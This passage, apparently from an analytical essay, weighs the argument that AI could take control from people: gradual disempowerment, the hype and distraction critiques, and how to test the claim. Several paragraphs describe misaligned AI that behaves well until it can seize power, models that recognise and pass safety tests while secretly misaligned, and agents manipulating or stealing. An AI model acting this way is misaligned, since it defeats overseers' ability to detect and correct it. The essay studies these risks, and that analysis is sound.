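Such a process doesn't need premise 4, since the AI systems need no goals of their own. It needs only a weak form of premise 1, because firms will hand work to an AI that is cheaper than a person, even if it is no more capable. Premise 3 also changes, because people can give up decisions that are theirs to make even when the AI isn't trying to get anything from them, as happened when people had Claude script their messages to partners. Competition matters more, since a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't.

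This is a second route to much the same conclusion, so it extends the argument instead of replacing it. If the first route had a 3% chance and the second an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 13%. The routes may also reinforce each other, because an AI with its own goals could much more easily steer a ministry that already followed AI advice on everything. Carlsmith describes misaligned systems that behave well long after release and seek power only once other failures have disrupted society enough to make the attempt worth the risk.

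Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit portray a society that does not resist as it heads towards disaster. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, but people who feel threatened also organise, protest and pass laws. Expectations alone can cause upheaval. For example, customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could disrupt society in this way before the AI arrives.

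There is already some evidence of such resistance. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow their industry down. Carlsmith also notes that countries cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents and that people have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. But a gradual loss of control might never produce an event as obvious as a nuclear accident. Public pressure also does not always favour human control, as the campaign to bring back GPT-4o showed.

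### Hype and distraction

Some critics conclude that the whole argument is marketing, or a way for the leading firms to get rules that suit them. They reason that a chief executive who warns that AI could take over the world is also telling investors that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful. Others say the argument distracts from harm that AI is already doing, for example when a faulty system wrongly refuses someone a loan or a welfare payment.

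A motive for giving a warning is a reason to discount it. If a chief executive would say the same thing whether or not the danger was real, the statement is not evidence either way. But the motive doesn't affect arguments that anyone can check, such as the arithmetic of the coffee robot, and academics ran some of the persuasion experiments. The motive matters more where the public has to take a company's word, as with the evidence about faster AI research that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

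Carlsmith wrote his 2021 report at Open Philanthropy and moved to Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he says he will try to stay financially comfortable with the company's shares losing value, but he recognises "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". One reader replied that someone assessing whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying no. This is a fair objection to relying on his judgement of Anthropic's models, but shares he received later cannot have influenced the estimate he published in 2021.

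Many of those who gave the warning had nothing to sell. Butler, Turing and Good wrote before there was an AI industry. Hinton left Google partly so that he could speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take them back. These cases are hard to explain as marketing, though sincere people can be wrong and warnings can bring fame and book sales. Kapoor and colleagues, who disagree with the warnings, observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share many AI chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome all other obstacles. Firms can also have a motive to dismiss the danger, since those that want to avoid regulation benefit if officials think it is a fantasy.

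Researchers have tested part of the claim about distraction. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made participants more worried about those risks, but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not cover organisations that fund research, or legislators. A parliament that spends a year on a superintelligence bill may well have no time for one on automated welfare decisions.

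If Kasirzadeh is right, however, present harms are the early stages of an accumulative catastrophe, so reducing them also reduces the risk of catastrophe. For example, training chatbots not to flatter people helps current users and would leave a later, misaligned system with one less way to manipulate people.

### Whether the argument can be tested

Some critics call the argument unfalsifiable because nobody can safely test whether AI would permanently take control from people, and if AI did take control, the evidence would come too late to be of use. They are especially suspicious of the idea that a misaligned AI would behave well until it was strong enough to take control, because defenders of this idea can dismiss good behaviour as cunning and so treat any behaviour as proof of the danger.

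That reasoning is mistaken, but the idea that a model is secretly misaligned can still be tested. If there is a 30% chance that a model is misaligned, a safety test might work as follows. A misaligned model passes 90% of the time, because it usually recognises the test, and an honest one passes 99% of the time. A failure then raises the chance of misalignment to 81%, while a pass lowers it only to 28%, so good behaviour is evidence of safety, but very weak evidence. With a better test, which a misaligned model passed only half the time, a pass would lower the chance to 18%. The defenders' case would be much weaker if models kept passing tests that they could not recognise.

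Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook is hard to test for a different reason. They write that many readers will find their thesis almost tautological. They also say that people should not become more sympathetic to it after a disappointing new model or more sceptical after a breakthrough, because the thesis is about how slowly society changes. This is consistent, but it means that news about what AI can do provides little evidence for or against it.

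In 2021, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026, which can now be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded. They conclude that capabilities are easier to predict than consequences. If so, forecasts about premise 1 deserve more trust than those about premises 3 and 5.

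Besides the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, the two sides disagree on several questions that observers could settle in the next few years.

| Question | What defenders of the argument tend to expect | What critics tend to expect |
|---|---|---|
| What will the world be like in 2027? | AI may be surpassing the best human researchers and forcing governments to respond | Much as it was in 2025, according to Narayanan and Kapoor |
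| Can AI forecast elections and other political events better than trained teams of people? | Yes, by a clear margin | No, because good teams with simple tools already avoid most of the errors that anyone could avoid |
| Can AI agents do open-ended research? | Yes, soon after they master tasks with checkable answers | Not soon, because the gap between the two kinds of task is growing |
| Will AI agents at work manipulate people for their own ends? | Yes, in cases that no user or operator set up | No, and apparent cases will turn out to have human instructions behind them |

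Some of these would be more informative than others. An AI that forecast elections brilliantly would show only that critics were wrong about how much one human skill could be improved on. A well-documented case of the last kind would be far more informative, because premise 4 has the least evidence from outside tests. Investigators would need the agent's full instructions and records to establish that nobody had prompted it, but its operator might not release them.

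Defenders also disagree among themselves about what will happen before any catastrophe. Carlsmith expects many smaller failures first, such as AI systems that steal money or manipulate people on a large scale before someone stops them. Soares doubts that misaligned AI will ever do trillions of dollars of damage without going on to destroy humanity, because he thinks few systems would be capable of the first but not the second. A decade of powerful AI without serious incidents would therefore be a good reason to worry less if Carlsmith is right, but a much weaker one if Soares is.
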